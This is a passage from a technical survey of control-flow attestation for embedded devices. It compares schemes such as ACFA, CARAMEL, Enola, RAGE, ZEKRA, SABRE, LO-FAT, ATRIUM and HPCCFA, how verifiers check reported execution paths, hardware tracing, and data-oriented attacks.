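Under ACFA's strict policy, the program stays stopped until the verifier approves the report, so an attacker who can block the network indefinitely can keep it stopped. Caulfield and colleagues think this policy suits devices such as a microcontroller in a nuclear facility, where running compromised code is worse than not running. It would be a poor choice for a device that has to keep working through a network failure. Both ACFA and TRACES can use a looser policy that lets the program resume after a time limit. In TRACES, the next report then includes both the undelivered log and the new one, but a compromised program can run for up to one more timer period.

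Waiting delays the program even when nothing is wrong. In ACFA's demonstration over a USB serial link, one round took 656 milliseconds with 1 KB of attested code and 768 milliseconds with 8 KB. The verifier's check took only about 2 milliseconds of that, and communication and cryptography on the slow processor took nearly all the rest. The demonstration program made about 6,000 transfers and sent four partial logs of 256 bytes, so it was paused for at least 2.6 seconds in total.

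More log memory means fewer stops, up to a point. With 0.5 KB and a deliberately short timer of 50 milliseconds, the syringe pump program sent nine reports in one run. With 1 KB it sent seven, because the timer now expired before the log was full.

Caulfield and colleagues found that TRACES added 12.5 to 268 milliseconds, from request to final report, to tasks that originally took 0.2 to 1.2 milliseconds. They set the triggers so that each program sent only one report. For programs with large logs, transmission took most of the added time.

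### Running the program while the log is on its way

*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) reduces the idle time with CARAMEL, an extension of ACFA. CARAMEL divides the log memory into two slices and gives the root of trust its own serial port. When the first slice is full, the trusted code authenticates it and returns control to the program, which fills the second slice while the hardware transmits the first. The verifier's reply triggers an interrupt, and if the verifier approves the log, the first slice becomes free again. CARAMEL stops the program to wait for a reply only if both slices fill up before one arrives, whereas ACFA stops it every time it sends a log.

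Lengert and colleagues compared the designs by running four programs on openMSP430: an ultrasonic sensor, a temperature sensor, a syringe pump and the motor control of a small rover. A round trip between prover and verifier took 100 milliseconds. The baseline was control-flow attestation without guaranteed delivery.

| Design | Log memory | Increase in run time over the baseline | Gain in processor utilisation over ACFA |
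|---|---|---|---|
| ACFA | 2 KB | 48.9–70.9% | – |
| CARAMEL | 2 KB | 24.8–41.3% | 7.4–65.0% |
| CARAMEL | 4 KB | 15.5–22.6% | 35.6–150% |

The fair comparison is between the two 2 KB designs, since the 4 KB version also benefits from twice as much memory. CARAMEL needs 2.2% more logic and 4.3% more storage elements than a chip with ACFA, mostly for the extra serial port.

Lengert and colleagues present this as a gain with no loss of security, which is true of the log because it still reaches the verifier unless the network is blocked forever. But a hijacked program can now keep running while the report that exposes it is in transit, until the verifier rejects the report or the second slice fills up. ACFA's strict policy would already have stopped it. CARAMEL's list of triggers also has no timer, so a hijacked program that adds little to the log might run even longer, possibly long enough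 for a syringe pump to deliver a dose.

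## How the verifier judges a reported path

Once the verifier has a report with a valid signature, it has to decide whether the reported path is acceptable. The difficulty depends mostly on the format of the evidence. The verifier can follow a full log through the program step by step, but if it receives only a hash, it has to work out which path could have produced it.

### Path explosion

A program with *n* independent two-way branches has 2^*n* possible paths, an exponential growth called path explosion. Forty branches give about 1.1 trillion paths, each with its own digest. At 32 bytes per digest, the verifier's database would take up about 35 terabytes, and ten more branches would make it 1,024 times larger.

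C-FLAT's loop counts keep repeated passes through a loop from increasing the number of possible paths. The server scheme ScaRR divides a run at checkpoints, which also limits the number because the path counts of separate segments add instead of multiplying. Neither technique reduces the number of paths through a long stretch of independent branches without a checkpoint.

The verifier could skip the database and generate permitted paths one by one until one hashes to the reported value. As Caulfield and colleagues point out, this also takes exponential time. Attacks take the longest to check, because the verifier must try every permitted path before concluding that none matches.

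With a full log, the verifier needs forty checks for the same forty branches. A real program's log can be very long, but the checking time grows roughly in proportion to its length.

### Replaying a log

The short run from the previous section shows how replay works. A function does not take a conditional branch, calls a second function through a pointer, and then both functions return. The log is e004, f000, e008, a100. The verifier has the program's binary and control-flow graph, and it keeps an emulated shadow stack, its own list of the addresses where unfinished functions should return. At the start, this list contains a100.

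1. **e004.** The verifier follows the code to the conditional branch, which has two permitted successors in the graph. One of them is e004, so the edge check passes.
2. **f000.** The next jump is a call through a pointer, and the instruction does not specify a fixed destination. The verifier looks up which functions the pointer may hold at this point and finds f000 among them. It adds e008, the address just after the call, to its shadow stack.
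3. **e008.** The second function returns. The verifier removes the newest address from the stack, e008, and compares it with the log. They match.
4. **a100.** The first function returns, and the remaining address matches too.

If an attacker had changed the first return address to e100, the check would fail at the third step, even if the graph contained an edge for that return.

The second step is the hardest to do well. To find the permitted destinations of an indirect call, the verifier uses data-flow analysis, which traces the values the program could have assigned to the pointer before the call. This is simple if the program sets the pointer once from a short table, but much harder if it copies the pointer between data structures or writes to it through other pointers.

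Replay is fast for small programs. Caulfield and colleagues measured 1.1 to 34.7 milliseconds on a desktop computer for logs that contained an attack. Logs from TRACES took longer to replay than logs from ACFA because TRACES leaves out branches with a fixed destination, and the verifier has to fill them in.

### When the graph permits too much

Replay is only as accurate as the graph it uses. Suppose a device's command handler calls either `report` or `pause` through a pointer. A third function, `erase_log`, takes the same type of argument, and the program calls it through a pointer elsewhere. An analysis that matches functions to calls by type alone lists all three as permitted destinations for the handler's call. If an attacker overwrites the handler's pointer with the address of `erase_log`, the edge check passes. The shadow stack check also passes, because `erase_log` returns normally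 to its caller.

A graph with such extra edges is called over-approximated. Ammar and colleagues describe a real attack of this kind, Control Jujutsu, which exploited imprecise graphs of the web servers Apache and nginx. The attack defeated control-flow integrity even with a shadow stack in place. Control-flow integrity is a defence in which the device itself checks each jump against a permitted set.

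A graph with missing edges causes the opposite problem, because the verifier rejects honest runs. *One for All and All for One* (Chilese, Mitev and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that earlier methods missed an average of 34.9% of a program's basic blocks. Many researchers assume that the graphs of microcontroller programs are complete, since these programs are simpler than desktop software. When it is unclear whether an edge belongs in the graph, *Enola* adds it, which avoids false alarms but leaves more room for attacks.

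Even with a perfect graph, the verifier could not tell whether a run was legitimate, because a permitted path may not be the intended one. For example, if an attacker corrupts `auth`, the log is identical to that of a legitimate privileged run, and every check in the replay passes.

To catch this, the verifier needs information about the particular run that isn't in the graph. For the syringe pump, the verifier in *Enola* compares the loop count with the dose it requested. Somebody has to write a rule like this for each program. If a program responds to its surroundings, the verifier may have no independent source for the input.

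### Backtracking in Enola

Enola keeps reports short without relying on a hash alone. Its report contains:

- the start address of each recorded block that the program executed, with the number of times it did so
- a short list of any indirect jump destinations that are not the start of a block
- two keyed hash chains, one over the destinations of forward jumps and one over return addresses

Each chain has the form *M_i* = H_K(*M_{i−1}*, *d_i*), where *K* is a secret key and *d_i* is the latest destination. The report's size grows with the number of different blocks in the program, regardless of how long the program runs.

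The verifier uses the counts to reconstruct the path. It starts at the program's entry point with an empty shadow stack. At a conditional branch, it picks a successor whose count is above zero, reduces that count by one and updates its own copy of the forward hash. At a call, it pushes the return address onto the stack. At a return, it pops the address and updates the other hash. When it reaches the program's exit, it compares both hashes with those in the report. If they don't match, it goes back to the last branch where it had an alternative and tries that.

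If the program makes ten passes through N4 and ten through N5 in C-FLAT's example loop, C-FLAT reports the same thing for all 184,756 possible orders. Enola's forward hash differs from one order to the next, so the verifier can tell them apart. If the verifier doesn't know the program's input, though, it may have to try up to 184,756 orders to find the right one. A computer can do that quickly, but with a hundred passes through each block there are about 9 × 10^58 orders, too many for any computer to search.

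*Enola* gives the worst case as O(2^|V|), where |V| is the number of basic blocks. That bound seems too low for loops like this one, which has seven blocks, because 2^7 is 128. The paper's practical estimate is O(2^*k* · *L*), where *L* is the length of the reconstructed run and *k* is the number of places where the counts allow more than one path. This fits the example if every undetermined pass counts as such a place, because 2^20 is about a million. *Enola* argues that *k* stays small in realistic embedded programs, including its largest test case, an RSA encryption program with 5,480 blocks, but its evaluation covers the device and the size of the reports, not the verifier's running time.

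The hashes may also be too short. *Enola* cites a collision probability of 2^−60 for the underlying cipher, but the processor instruction that computes each hash outputs only 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. In a loop without function calls, only the forward hash depends on the order of the passes. If more than a few billion orders fit the counts, the verifier will probably find a permitted order whose hash matches the reported one by coincidence, even if the real run was an attack.

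Enola shrinks the reports considerably. On the Embench programs, compiled for speed, they averaged 397 bytes, compared with 21,009 for BLAST. For a program that searches an archive, the report shrank from 257,756 bytes to 1,072. The hardware computes each hash in 12 processor cycles, whereas BLAKE2s, a software hash function common in earlier schemes, takes at least 5,768.

Enola does less well on run time. On an Arm Cortex-M85 design running at 25 MHz, it increased the run time of the Embench programs by an average of 279% to 432%, depending on compiler settings. BLAST's average overhead on the same suite was 67% according to its developers and 185% according to *Enola*, though on a faster class of processor. Enola's overhead also varies a lot within one program. In the syringe pump program, it was 1.3% when the pump moved the syringe and 67.9% when it read in the quantity, a short task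 that is mostly a tight loop.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

RAGE, a scheme by Chilese and colleagues, avoids the problem of building an accurate control-flow graph by having the verifier learn from recorded runs. It needs neither the program's code nor its full graph. The prover sends the addresses of the blocks it executed in a run known to be honest. The verifier uses these addresses to build a partial graph and records details about each block, such as how often the program visited it and when it first and last did so.

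The verifier then trains a small graph neural network (8,128 parameters), a machine learning model that takes nodes and edges as input. The network maps each block to a point, placing blocks with similar roles close together. The verifier measures the distance from each point in a new run to the nearest point in the reference run, and uses the largest distance as the score. An average would hide most attacks, because an attack usually affects a few blocks among thousands. If the score is above a threshold, the verifier rejects the run.

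RAGE trains its network on a single run, but it needs further honest runs to set the threshold. Chilese and colleagues recorded at least 99 runs of each program. They report that RAGE detected 40 real exploits, which they built from an existing collection of buffer-overflow attacks. They also created artificial attacks by editing the records of honest runs:

| Programs | F1 score, return-oriented attacks | F1 score, data-oriented attacks | Honest runs rejected |
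|---|---|---|---|
| Embench | 98.03% | 91.01% | 3.19% |
| OpenSSL encryption | 97.49% | 84.42% | 5.47% |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks that the verifier detects with the share of its alarms that are justified. It depends on how many attacks the test set contains, and real devices are attacked far less often. The false positive rate in the last column therefore matters more in practice. If a device runs a program like those in Embench and reports once an hour, a false positive rate of 3.19% means about five false alarms a week, compared with about nine at the OpenSSL rate.

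The data-oriented attacks are the more interesting test because an edge check would accept every jump in them. Chilese and colleagues created them by inserting extra steps into an honest run, using only jumps that the run already contained. RAGE can still flag these paths as suspicious, without a rule about the program's purpose, because the extra steps change how often and when the program visits certain blocks. But an honest run that handles a rare error may look just as unusual, and the operator can't tell from the score what went wrong.

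### Proving that a path is valid without revealing it

All of these methods assume the verifier is allowed to see how the program ran. An operator may not want that, because a path can reveal private inputs (the syringe pump's loop count shows the dose) and program details that would help an attacker. *ZEKRA* (2023), by Debes, Dushku and colleagues, addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

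*Convincing Without Revealing* (Debes, 2022) describes a scheme in which the prover first attests to the path it took. A more powerful machine, called the worker, then proves that this path follows the program's control-flow graph and that its returns match a shadow stack, because a small device can't compute the proof itself. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the path or the graph. It needs a hash of the graph from somebody it trusts, since otherwise the worker could use a graph that permits any path.

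Checking a proof takes the verifier about 2 milliseconds, whatever the size of the program. The worker does most of the computation. It must express the whole check as a fixed set of arithmetic constraints, and the more constraints there are, the longer the proof takes to generate. In an example published with the *ZEKRA* code, a check that allows for up to 500 blocks, 500 steps and 15 nested calls requires 336,230 constraints.

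A limit of 500 steps is very low. The example program, which computes a checksum, has only 88 blocks but executes 3,090 steps. It fits within the limit only because the software first collapses 1,023 repetitions of a three-step loop into one, leaving 24 steps. Each remaining step records a jump type and two addresses but no count, so the proof apparently doesn't show how often the loop ran. In the syringe pump, such a proof would not reveal an attack that changed the dose.

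### The missing verifier

In their survey for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Ammar and colleagues criticise the field for neglecting the verifier. They write that most papers concentrate on the prover and assume that a verifier will be able to interpret the evidence. These papers either leave the verifier for future work or implement simple checks against a graph and a shadow stack. RAGE and ZEKRA were the only alternatives they found. Nobody had yet shown a verifier that used the evidence to uncover a complex attack and its cause, although this was one of the main arguments for sending the evidence.

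C-FLAT and ACFA each came with a simple verifier, and Enola's is 694 lines of Python, but none of the three traces an attack to the bug that allowed it.

Two of the survey's three authors then helped to build such a verifier. SABRE, which Caulfield and colleagues presented in 2025 after the first version of the survey had appeared, takes a full log and the program's binary, without source code. It looks for the instruction that corrupted a code pointer and tries to repair the program. In one of their examples, it proceeds like this:

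1. Replay fails at the 17th log entry, where a function called F2 returns to the wrong address.
2. The program stored the correct return address when it called F2, so the corruption must have happened after that call. SABRE searches backwards and finds the call at the 8th entry.
3. SABRE works through the instructions executed between these two entries. It has no copy of the device's memory, so it uses symbols for unknown values and calls the location of the return address X. The instruction that writes to X is the one that caused the corruption.
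4. If the program had already released the memory at X, SABRE classifies the bug as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has given up. If the write is part of a loop, SABRE classifies it as a buffer overflow.
5. For an overflow, SABRE makes a copy of the faulty function with a bounds check and redirects the call to the copy. For a use-after-free, it deletes the instruction that released the memory.
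6. It repeats the analysis on the patched program with the same path. If the return address stays intact, it accepts the patch.

For corrupted function pointers, the search in the second step follows the pointer's value back through registers and memory to where the program first set it.

Caulfield and colleagues tested SABRE on programs from BEEBS, a benchmark suite for embedded devices, using logs from ACFA and TRACES. They inserted an overflow or a use-after-free into the last function that each main program calls, and their attack made the main program restart endlessly. They report the time each stage took and the size of the patches, but no success rate. The symbolic analysis took 0.9 to 19.5 seconds, far longer than any other stage except the similar check of the finished patch. The longest stretch it covered on the Arm chip was 7,750 instructions. SABRE could take an hour or more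 to analyze a function that executes millions of instructions before it returns. The overflow patches added about 265 bytes on average on the MSP430 chip and 190 on the Arm chip.

The patches are conservative. A binary doesn't show where one variable ends and the next begins, so SABRE often has to treat a function's whole area of the stack as the buffer. Its bounds check protects the return address, but an overflow can still reach other variables in that area. If `auth` were one of them, an attacker could still corrupt the login decision. When a patch deletes a release of memory, the program never gets that memory back.

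SABRE answers the part of the criticism about root causes, at least for two common kinds of bug in small programs, by showing that a full log can be enough to find and fix the bug. The part about complex attacks remains open. Ammar and colleagues mention control-flow bending, in which an attacker stays within even the strictest static graph by using functions that can overwrite their own return addresses. They expect such attacks to be visible in a log, but nobody had tested how well a verifier would detect them. SABRE's tests used attacks that its developers had written and that a basic replay detects. SABRE begins its search at the first forbidden jump, so it cannot start if an attacker corrupts only data and every jump is permitted.

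## Recording branches with processor hardware

C-FLAT's software takes about 40 microseconds to record one branch. The processor computes each branch's destination anyway, so a circuit beside it can record the destination while the program keeps running. Some researchers have designed such circuits. Others use the debugging and performance features of existing chips, which need no new hardware but were not designed to produce evidence against an attacker.

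### A branch monitor in LO-FAT

*LO-FAT* describes a monitor for Pulpino, a small open-source processor that uses the RISC-V instruction set. In every clock cycle, a branch filter reads the current instruction and its address. It passes only the sources and destinations of branches, jumps and returns to a hash engine. The program needs no rewriting, which removes the risk of a rewriting tool missing a branch.

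Loops are harder to handle, because nothing in an unmodified program marks where a loop begins. As a rule of thumb, the filter treats a backward jump as closing a loop if it does not save a return address, since a function call would save one. The monitor describes each pass through the loop as a string of bits, with 1 for a jump taken and 0 for a jump not taken. In the example loop from the C-FLAT section, a pass through N5 gives 011, because the program stays in the loop at N2 (0), jumps to N5 at N3 (1), and jumps back to the start at N6 (1). A pass through N4 gives 0011, because the program does not jump at N3 but then has to jump over N5.

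The bit string indexes a table of counters. If its counter is zero, the path is new and the monitor hashes its branches. Otherwise the monitor adds one to the counter. Each lookup takes one clock cycle, but the table needs a counter for every possible string. With strings of up to 16 bits and eight-bit counters, each table takes 64 KB, and LO-FAT has three so that it can follow loops nested three deep. Tracking one more branch would double the memory. An eight-bit counter can count only to 255, and the syringe pump's motor loop exceeds that at a dose of about 38 microlitres, so a real pump would need wider counters.

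The 32-bit destination of an indirect jump inside a loop would not fit in the string, so the monitor gives each new destination a four-bit number. When it runs out of numbers, it records zeros, from which the verifier can infer only that the loop exceeded the limit.

LO-FAT runs at up to 80 MHz on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, at the same clock speed as Pulpino. It adds about 20% to the logic of the whole Pulpino system and uses 49 memory blocks of 36 kilobits each, nearly all for the loop tables. In simulations with code from the syringe pump and other embedded programs, it never made the processor wait. The hash engine accepts one branch per cycle for nine cycles and then pauses for three, while a small buffer holds any branches that arrive. The claim of zero overhead excludes the work of signing and sending the report after the run. A server processor would need a much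 faster monitor, since it runs at several gigahertz and can complete more than one branch per cycle.

### Swapped memory and ATRIUM

LO-FAT assumes that nobody can change the program's code while it runs, but an attacker with physical access to the device might be able to. If they control the program memory, they can supply the approved code while the device computes its static hash, and different code afterwards. *Atrium* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates such attacks on then-recent attestation schemes. They are called time-of-check to time-of-use attacks because the code changes between being checked and being run.

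If the attacker replaces the instructions in N3 of the `auth` program with others of the same length that end in the same jump, the path is still N1→N3→N4, at the same addresses, so LO-FAT computes the usual hash. ATRIUM would compute a different one, because it takes the instructions from the processor's pipeline and hashes them along with the path. Its hash covers the code that the processor executed, even if memory held different code during the static check. ATRIUM accounts for physical attacks on memory, which are usually excluded, but it still trusts the processor.

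ATRIUM hashes each loop separately, which limits the number of valid hashes. Sha and colleagues give the example of a program with five loops in a row, each with up to ten passes. The verifier has to store 51 values, compared with 100,000 if a single hash covered the whole run.

A monitor's relative overhead depends on the size of the chip, though Zeitouni and colleagues describe ATRIUM's area and run-time overhead as minimal. LO-FAT uses about 3,200 lookup tables, the basic units of logic, on its test FPGA. A complete MSP430 microcontroller core uses 1,904, according to *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019). That paper compares LO-FAT and ATRIUM with LiteHAX, a related monitor that also covers data. LiteHAX is the smallest of the three, but it would still nearly double the MSP430's logic and quadruple its registers.

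*Tiny-CFA* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2020) concludes that such monitors require too much hardware for the smallest devices. The auditing scheme ACFA needs less than a fifth as many lookup tables as LiteHAX, Caulfield and colleagues report, because it records branches in hardware and leaves the cryptography to trusted software.

### Intel Processor Trace

A larger obstacle is that nobody can add these monitors to an existing chip. Arias, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *LAHEL* to attestation schemes that change the processor's design. However, many processors already have a unit that records branches for debugging. Intel has included one, called Processor Trace, since its fifth generation of Core processors.

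Processor Trace writes a stream of short packets to memory and leaves out whatever a reader can work out from the program's binary:

- A conditional branch adds one bit, for taken or not taken. A one-byte packet holds up to six of these bits.
- An indirect jump or call adds an address packet. It consists of a header byte and the lower part of the address, usually two, four or six bytes, because the processor omits the upper part if it has not changed.
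- A jump or call with a fixed destination adds nothing.
- A return adds one bit if it goes to the instruction after the matching call, and an address packet if it goes anywhere else.

The four-step run from the section on path logs would produce roughly this trace, if tracing began after the call to the first function:

```
e004   branch not taken                  1 byte
f000   call through a pointer            3 bytes
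e008   return to the matching call       1 byte
a100   return to a caller not traced     3 bytes
```

The total is 8 bytes, the same as a verbatim log with two-byte addresses. If an attacker changed the first return address to e100, the trace would contain an address packet with e100 instead of the single bit for that return, revealing the forgery.

Processor Trace saves space in longer runs. A verbatim log of a run with 600 conditional branches, 200 fixed jumps, 50 indirect calls and 50 matching returns would take 7,200 bytes with eight-byte addresses. If the calls are evenly spaced and their destinations lie close together, Processor Trace needs about 150 bytes for the bits and 150 for the addresses, plus occasional synchronisation packets. Even so, a core that executes a billion conditional branches per second produces at least 167 MB of trace data per second from those branches alone.

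*LO-FAT* rejected Processor Trace for attestation because the trace omits every event that static analysis can supply. A verifier with the binary can fill in those gaps, as it does for TRACES, so the objection seems weak. However, the verifier must assume that the processor executed that binary. Processor Trace does not record instructions, so it would miss the memory swap that ATRIUM detects.

Few attestation schemes have used Processor Trace. Sha and colleagues describe a 2021 scheme by Papamartzivanos and colleagues in which a monitor in the Linux kernel watches system calls and the program's configuration by default. The prover turns on Processor Trace to collect details only if the monitor finds a violation. *LightFAt* (Gonzalez-Gomez, Nassar and colleagues, 2024), a second-hand source, gives the scheme's overhead as up to 36 times on average and up to 1,000 times in the worst case,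 but later gives it as 3.2 times.

### Arm CoreSight and the Micro Trace Buffer

CoreSight is Arm's family of debugging and tracing components. Its trace unit, called a macrocell, also writes one short symbol per branch and an address for each indirect jump, so the four-step run would take about as much space as on an Intel chip. Unlike Processor Trace, it also writes a symbol for each fixed jump. The data can go to a small buffer on the chip, to main memory, or through pins to an external probe. NVIDIA has published no equivalent for its GPUs.

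Two 2018 papers on tracking sensitive data through programs measured how much CoreSight tracing slows programs. *A small and adaptive coprocessor for information flow tracking in ARM SoCs* found no noticeable slowdown. *Towards a hardware-assisted information flow tracking ecosystem for ARM processors* found a negligible slowdown on the MiBench benchmark programs but did not test the worst case. Its traces also contained stray packets from switches between programs, which a verifier would have to separate from the program's own path.

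Arias and colleagues built their attestation scheme, LAHEL, on CoreSight macrocells. Burmester built a complete prototype for a bachelor's thesis, *Retrofitting Remote Control Flow Attestation for Arm TrustZone*. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone's secure world, controls the tracing. One component of the prototype generates reference measurements of valid runs, and a verifier compares each trace with them.

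Some of Arm's smaller microcontrollers have a simpler unit, the Micro Trace Buffer. Whenever execution jumps, it writes the source and destination addresses to ordinary on-chip memory, at four bytes each. A branch not taken leaves no entry. The four-step run therefore takes 24 bytes. The longer run takes 4,800 bytes if the program takes half of its conditional branches. That would overflow a 4 KB buffer, which holds 512 jumps. The format is bulky but needs no decoding.

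*RAP-Track* (Joia Neto, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes) uses this buffer for attestation, together with the Data Watchpoint and Trace Unit, which can detect when execution reaches chosen addresses. Hardware tracking avoids software logging's frequent switches into the secure world. Newer Arm microcontrollers can also check return addresses and jump targets as the program runs. *RunPBA* (Cirne, 2025) reports failed checks to a verifier, with a run-time overhead of 1.1% and 4.7% on two benchmark suites.

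### Weaknesses of a debug trace as evidence

None of these tracing units signs its output, so the evidence is only as reliable as the software that manages the buffer. On an Intel machine, that is normally the operating system kernel or the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines. An attacker who controls that software can turn tracing off during an attack or edit the packets before anything signs them. This matters less if the operating system is assumed to be trustworthy, as Lindenmeier and colleagues assume. TrustZone can protect the tracing controls better, provided that the secure world denies the normal world access to the tracing registers.

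Packets can also go missing. A busy Intel core may produce them faster than it can write them to memory. It then drops some and inserts a marker to show the gap. The Micro Trace Buffer normally overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. An attacker could cause an overflow deliberately and act during the gap. The safe policy is to reject every trace with missing data, but uncompromised programs sometimes cause overflows too. LO-FAT avoids the problem because its hash engine and buffer can handle a branch in every cycle.

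Decoding takes time because most packets contain no addresses. To match a bit to its branch, the decoder has to follow the program's binary from block to block, repeating in software what the processor did at full speed. Special hardware can help, such as the decoder in *Towards a hardware-assisted information flow tracking ecosystem for ARM processors*, which uses just 308 lookup tables but only unpacks the addresses and does not check the path.

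Intel processors stop tracing when they enter a production SGX enclave, a type of trusted execution environment, because a program's path can reveal its secrets. They can trace a debug enclave, but the host can read that enclave's memory, so it is unsuitable for secrets. Intel's TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines from the host, lets a virtual machine trace itself if its configuration allows this. The kernel inside the virtual machine then controls the trace buffer, so an attacker who takes over that kernel can falsify the trace.

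The natural place to collect the trace is the trusted layer that switches execution into and out of the protected area. Pott and colleagues propose such a design, which could accept records from any tracing hardware. On TDX machines, however, only Intel can change that layer.

### Event counters in LightFAt

Most modern processors also have a performance monitoring unit, which counts events such as executed instructions, branches and cache accesses. The counts don't record the order of events, but collecting them adds little overhead and storing them takes almost no space.

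LightFAt measures instructions per clock cycle and accesses to the first-level cache, the small, fast memory closest to the processor core. When the program reaches a chosen trigger point, a trusted service reads the counters every millisecond for 300 milliseconds. The prover signs the readings, and the verifier averages each measure, reducing the sampled stretch of execution to two numbers.

The verifiers in RAGE and LightFAt both learn normal behaviour from uncompromised runs, but LightFAt's does not need a control-flow graph. It uses local outlier factor, a method that flags a point if the data around it is much sparser than the data around its nearest neighbours.

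Gonzalez-Gomez and colleagues tested LightFAt on a desktop AMD processor with a program they had written, which reads, filters, encrypts and saves sensor data and has a buffer overflow. Their attacks injected code or skipped stages such as encryption. They collected 1,500 honest runs with varied inputs and 1,500 runs with attacks. LightFAt missed 1.18% of the attacks and rejected 5.61% of the honest runs. The monitoring added 1.26% to the run time, and the verifier took about 3 microseconds to reach each verdict.

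The false-alarm rate is about the same as RAGE's for OpenSSL encryption. The paper's accuracy of 95.62% and precision of 96.40% are hard to reconcile with these error rates, because the accuracy would require about 28% of the test runs to be attacks and the precision would require about 60%.

The attacks in the test were large, since skipping a whole stage changes what the processor does for much of the measured period. A short attack would be far harder to detect. At 3.7 GHz, 300 milliseconds contain about 1.1 billion clock cycles, so an attack that takes 10,000 of them would barely change either average. LightFAt also relies on the system's administrator being trustworthy, and does not detect anything that happens outside the measured period.

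### Predicted counts in HPCCFA

HPCCFA, a scheme by Pott and colleagues, derives the permitted counts from the program instead of learning them. This works only for events whose counts are the same each time the same code runs, such as executed instructions but not cache misses. The test board, a RISC-V VisionFive 2, could count three quantities at once: all instructions, all branches and jumps, and integer loads from memory.

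The program runs in an enclave on top of a trusted security monitor. Each time execution leaves the enclave, the monitor saves the counts and the current position in the program. It also locks the memory that the enclave shares with the outside. A second enclave then checks the counts, and the monitor unlocks the memory only if they pass. A hijacked program therefore cannot send secrets out through that memory before the check, though it might still leak them through side channels.

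For the check, the verifier looks for a route through the control-flow graph that explains the counts. It writes them as

*m* = *p* + *x*₁*v*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *m* is the list of measured counts, *p* is the contribution of a route without loops, *v*ᵢ is that of one pass through loop *i*, and *x*ᵢ is the number of passes. Each *x*ᵢ must be a whole number and cannot be negative.

Suppose the route contributes 20 instructions, 4 branches and 5 loads, or (20, 4, 5). Each pass through loop A adds (6, 2, 1), and each pass through loop B adds (10, 2, 3). If the monitor measures (52, 12, 13), subtracting the route leaves (32, 8, 8), which equals two passes through each loop. If an attacker skips one load instruction, the remainder is (31, 8, 7). The verifier rejects this run because each pass through either loop adds an even number of instructions, so no combination of passes gives 31. But if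 the attacker adds six instructions, including two branches and one load, the counts match one more pass through loop A and the verifier accepts the run.

The more loops there are between two measurements, the more totals the verifier can explain. In their tests, Pott and colleagues took recorded runs of two programs and replaced one basic block at a time with another, as a small attack might. The first program prints a greeting, and the second creates a key, signs a message and checks the signature. The figures in brackets weight each stretch between measurements by its number of instructions.

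| Set-up | Attacks detected, greeting | Attacks detected, signing | Run time of signing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 counters | 92.4% (97.1%) | 74.3% (0.0%) | 2.32 times the original |
| 17 simulated counters | 99.6% (99.9%) | 90.0% (9.2%) | Not measured |
| 17 simulated counters, more measurements | 99.6% (99.9%) | 100% (100%) | 14.44 times the original |

The weighted figures are more informative because nearly all of the signing program's work happened in a few long stretches full of loops. With three counters, the verifier detected almost nothing in those stretches, yet the program looked reasonably well protected because most of its 30 stretches were short. Adding counters helped little, and detection became reliable only when Pott and colleagues inserted measurement points inside the loops, which raised the number of stretches to 102,619.

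The last row combines detection rates that assume 17 simultaneous counters with a slowdown measured on a real board, which has only three. Checking the counts took another 23 minutes on a server processor, for a program that normally runs in 0.81 seconds. Only 788 of the stretches were distinct, so reusing earlier verdicts would cut the check to 69 seconds.

HPCCFA should never reject a legitimate run if its control-flow graph is complete, because it accepts any total that a permitted route could produce. The analysis tool missed some destinations of indirect calls, so Pott and colleagues had to add them with a modified compiler. The scheme also cannot handle recursive functions, so the verifier skips the parts of the start-up code that contain them.

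## Attesting data as well as control flow

A processor's branch record contains only jumps, no matter how accurate it is. Data-flow attestation adds signed evidence about a program's inputs or critical variables. Whether the verifier needs that evidence depends on what corrupted data changes.

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *OAT*, describe a robotic arm that takes commands from a remote controller. In outline, its main loop does this:

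```
cmd = (operation, position)        received from the controller
read the sensor into a buffer      may overflow into cmd
find the function for cmd.operation and call it with cmd.position
```

An attacker who has tampered with the sensor can overwrite the command after it arrives by sending a reading too long for the buffer. If the attacker changes the operation, the arm runs a different function. Every jump is still permitted, because the lookup can return that function. But the path log records which function ran, and a controller that compares this with the operation it requested will detect the change.

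Suppose the attacker changes only the position, from 40 to 90. The arm still runs the function the controller requested. The path differs only if that function takes a different branch or makes more loop passes for 90 than for 40. If it only writes the number to a motor register, the log is identical to that of a run without the attack.

### How corrupted data can do the work of code

Repeated data corruption can let an attacker run a second program that exists only as data. For example, a program might handle requests in a loop where each pass, depending on the request, executes either `*p = *q`, which copies a value from one memory location to another, or `*p = *p + n`, which adds to a value. If a memory error lets the attacker set `p`, `q` and `n` before each pass, the attacker can choose a sequence of copies and additions, and the loop acts as an interpreter for them.

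*Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the general method. Short instruction sequences, called data-oriented gadgets, simulate assignment, arithmetic and conditional jumps, which together are enough for any computation. A dispatcher, usually a loop, links the gadgets. They don't have to run consecutively, and the program never leaves its control-flow graph.

In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu, Shinde and colleagues tested how common such gadgets are. In eight of nine real programs, they found gadgets that could simulate arbitrary computation, and they confirmed that two of the programs allowed Turing-complete attacks. One of their working exploits ran a network bot that obeyed the attacker's commands. Another changed memory permissions, which an attacker must do to get around write-or-execute protection.

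A long data-oriented programming attack may still show up in the control-flow path, because its dispatcher has to loop many times. *DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) argues that a verifier can detect such an attack from the unexpected number of iterations. This is plausible for a loop with a known limit, but a loop that handles requests as they arrive has no expected number of iterations.

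### Checking critical variables in OAT

OAT attests one operation at a time, such as moving the arm, between a start and an end that the programmer marks. For the path it uses the mixed format described earlier, with forward jumps listed and returns hashed. For data it enforces a rule on each critical variable *v*:

value of *v* at a read = value of *v* after the last permitted write

The compiler adds instructions at every place where the program is supposed to read or write a critical variable, and these instructions report to a measurement engine in TrustZone's secure world. If the position is marked as critical, the attack on the arm goes as follows.

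1. The program stores 40 as the position. The engine saves its own copy of the value, labelled with the variable's address.
2. The sensor reading overflows and changes the position in memory to 90. The engine's copy is still 40.
3. When the program reads the position, the engine compares 90 with 40 and records a failure.

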